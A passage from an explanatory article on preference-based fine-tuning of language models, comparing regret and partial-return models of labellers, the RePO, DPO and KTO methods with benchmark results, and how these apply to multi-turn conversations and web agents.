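where $\mu$ is the behaviour policy, the one that generated the text. Knox and colleagues' regret instead subtracts $Q^*$, which assumes that the best policy takes over after the step.

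In the corridor, if we ignore the KL penalty, a step from cell 4 toward the goal has zero regret under Knox and colleagues' definition. Under the new definition, the same step by the coin-tossing agent has a regret of $-4 - (-55) = 51$, because the agent will probably wander afterwards. A step away has a regret of 77, so the step toward the goal still scores better, but both scores include the agent's expected future mistakes. The idea is close to that of Assmus and colleagues, whose imagined labeller also expects the agent in the clip to carry on as before.

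In RePO, the score of each step is DPO's log-ratio minus a penalty for how far the behaviour policy departs from the best policy later on. To avoid generating many continuations, the method estimates the penalty from the rest of the text it already has:

$$\alpha\left[\log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \log \frac{\pi(a_{t+l} \mid s_{t+l})}{\mu(a_{t+l} \mid s_{t+l})}\right]$$

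Here $\alpha$ plays the role of DPO's $\beta$, and $T$ is the last step. A step scores higher if the policy being trained assigns a higher probability to what follows than the behaviour policy did. When $\mu$ is unknown, a variant called RePO_det assumes that the behaviour policy assigned probability 1 to every token it generated.

The researchers fine-tuned small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and compared RePO with several other methods. The strongest rival was KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which draws on prospect theory and needs only a good-or-bad label for each response. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judging model prefers the fine-tuned model's responses, and the AlpacaEval scores here are corrected for length. GSM8K and MATH are sets of math problems. All figures are percentages.

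| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 1.7 billion | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.7 billion | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K | 1.7 billion | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 4 billion | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH | 4 billion | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beat DPO on all six tests in the table, often by a wide margin, but KTO beat RePO on four of them. The size of RePO's gain over DPO is uncertain because a separate analysis in the paper gives DPO a MATH score of 63.7 on the 4-billion-parameter model instead of 56.7, which would shrink RePO's lead from 8.9 points to 1.8.

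On the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from a different family, RePO_det raised the MATH score from 42.2 to 46.5, while DPO lowered it to 34.6. However, RePO_det slightly lowered the GSM8K score, from 82.0 to 80.4.

Another experiment tested whether RePO already favors finished solutions over unfinished ones. The team cut the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, from correct solutions and added pairs that marked the complete version as preferred. With 30,000 such pairs, DPO's GSM8K score on the smaller model rose from 72.6 to 77.7. RePO's score hardly changed, from 80.5 to 80.3, which suggests that its objective favors finished solutions even without the extra pairs.

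RePO's results are evidence that accounting for where a text came from and how it continues makes a better training loss, but they don't show that people choose by regret. Four language models generated the responses in the synthetic dataset of roughly 16,000 general preference pairs, and correctness determined the labels in mathematics. A method can also do well for reasons unrelated to its theory of human behavior, as KTO's results suggest, since KTO starts from a quite different theory.

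### Whole conversations and agent runs

The choice between sum and regret matters again when a segment contains several replies. Knox points out in his talk that a discount factor of zero gives absurd results for such segments. The discounted sum for two replies is $r_0 + 0 \cdot r_1$, so the partial-return model ignores the second reply, even if it insults the user. A regret model would add the advantages of both replies.

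A discount factor of 1 removes that problem but not the others. If labellers compare excerpts from the middle of different conversations, one chatbot may have started with a friendly user and the other with an angry one. The partial return leaves out that difference, as it does for clips of robots. Comparing whole conversations that begin with the same prompt makes the starting points equal, but the outcome still depends partly on chance, because the chatbot doesn't control what the user writes.

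AI agents that browse the web or run programs face the same difficulty. Rafailov and colleagues propose DPO for such agents as future work, and suggest that training on full runs could teach them to explore well. But their derivation assumes that the next state is simply the old text plus the agent's own token. If a website or a user supplies some of the text, the values no longer cancel completely:

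$$\sum_t r_t = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \sum_t \big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1})]\big)$$

The last sum is the effect of luck, which Knox and colleagues' regret leaves out. The log-ratios equal the partial return without this effect. That quantity differs from the negated regret only by the value of the starting state. When a task involves chance, DPO's score therefore matches labellers who judge by regret, but not those who judge by partial return.

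Suppose an agent can look up a fact, which always earns 9, or guess, which earns 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Guessing earns 8 on average, so looking the fact up is better. Labellers who judge by partial return choose a lucky guess over a look-up with probability 0.73 and almost never choose an unlucky one, so they prefer the guess in about 58% of comparisons. If the agent writes nothing after the result arrives, DPO scores only the decision and makes guessing more likely. Labellers who judge by regret choose the look-up with probability 0.73, and DPO then learns to look the fact up.

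A separate reward model can handle the first group of labellers, because its input includes the outcome. It can learn that a lucky guess is worth 1 more than a look-up and an unlucky guess 9 less, and reinforcement learning then averages over lucky and unlucky guesses. The agents that Rafailov and colleagues have in mind resemble WebGPT, which browses the web before it answers and receives feedback on its final output. Users who see only that output have little basis for judging the decisions behind it, so their feedback is likely to reflect luck as well.
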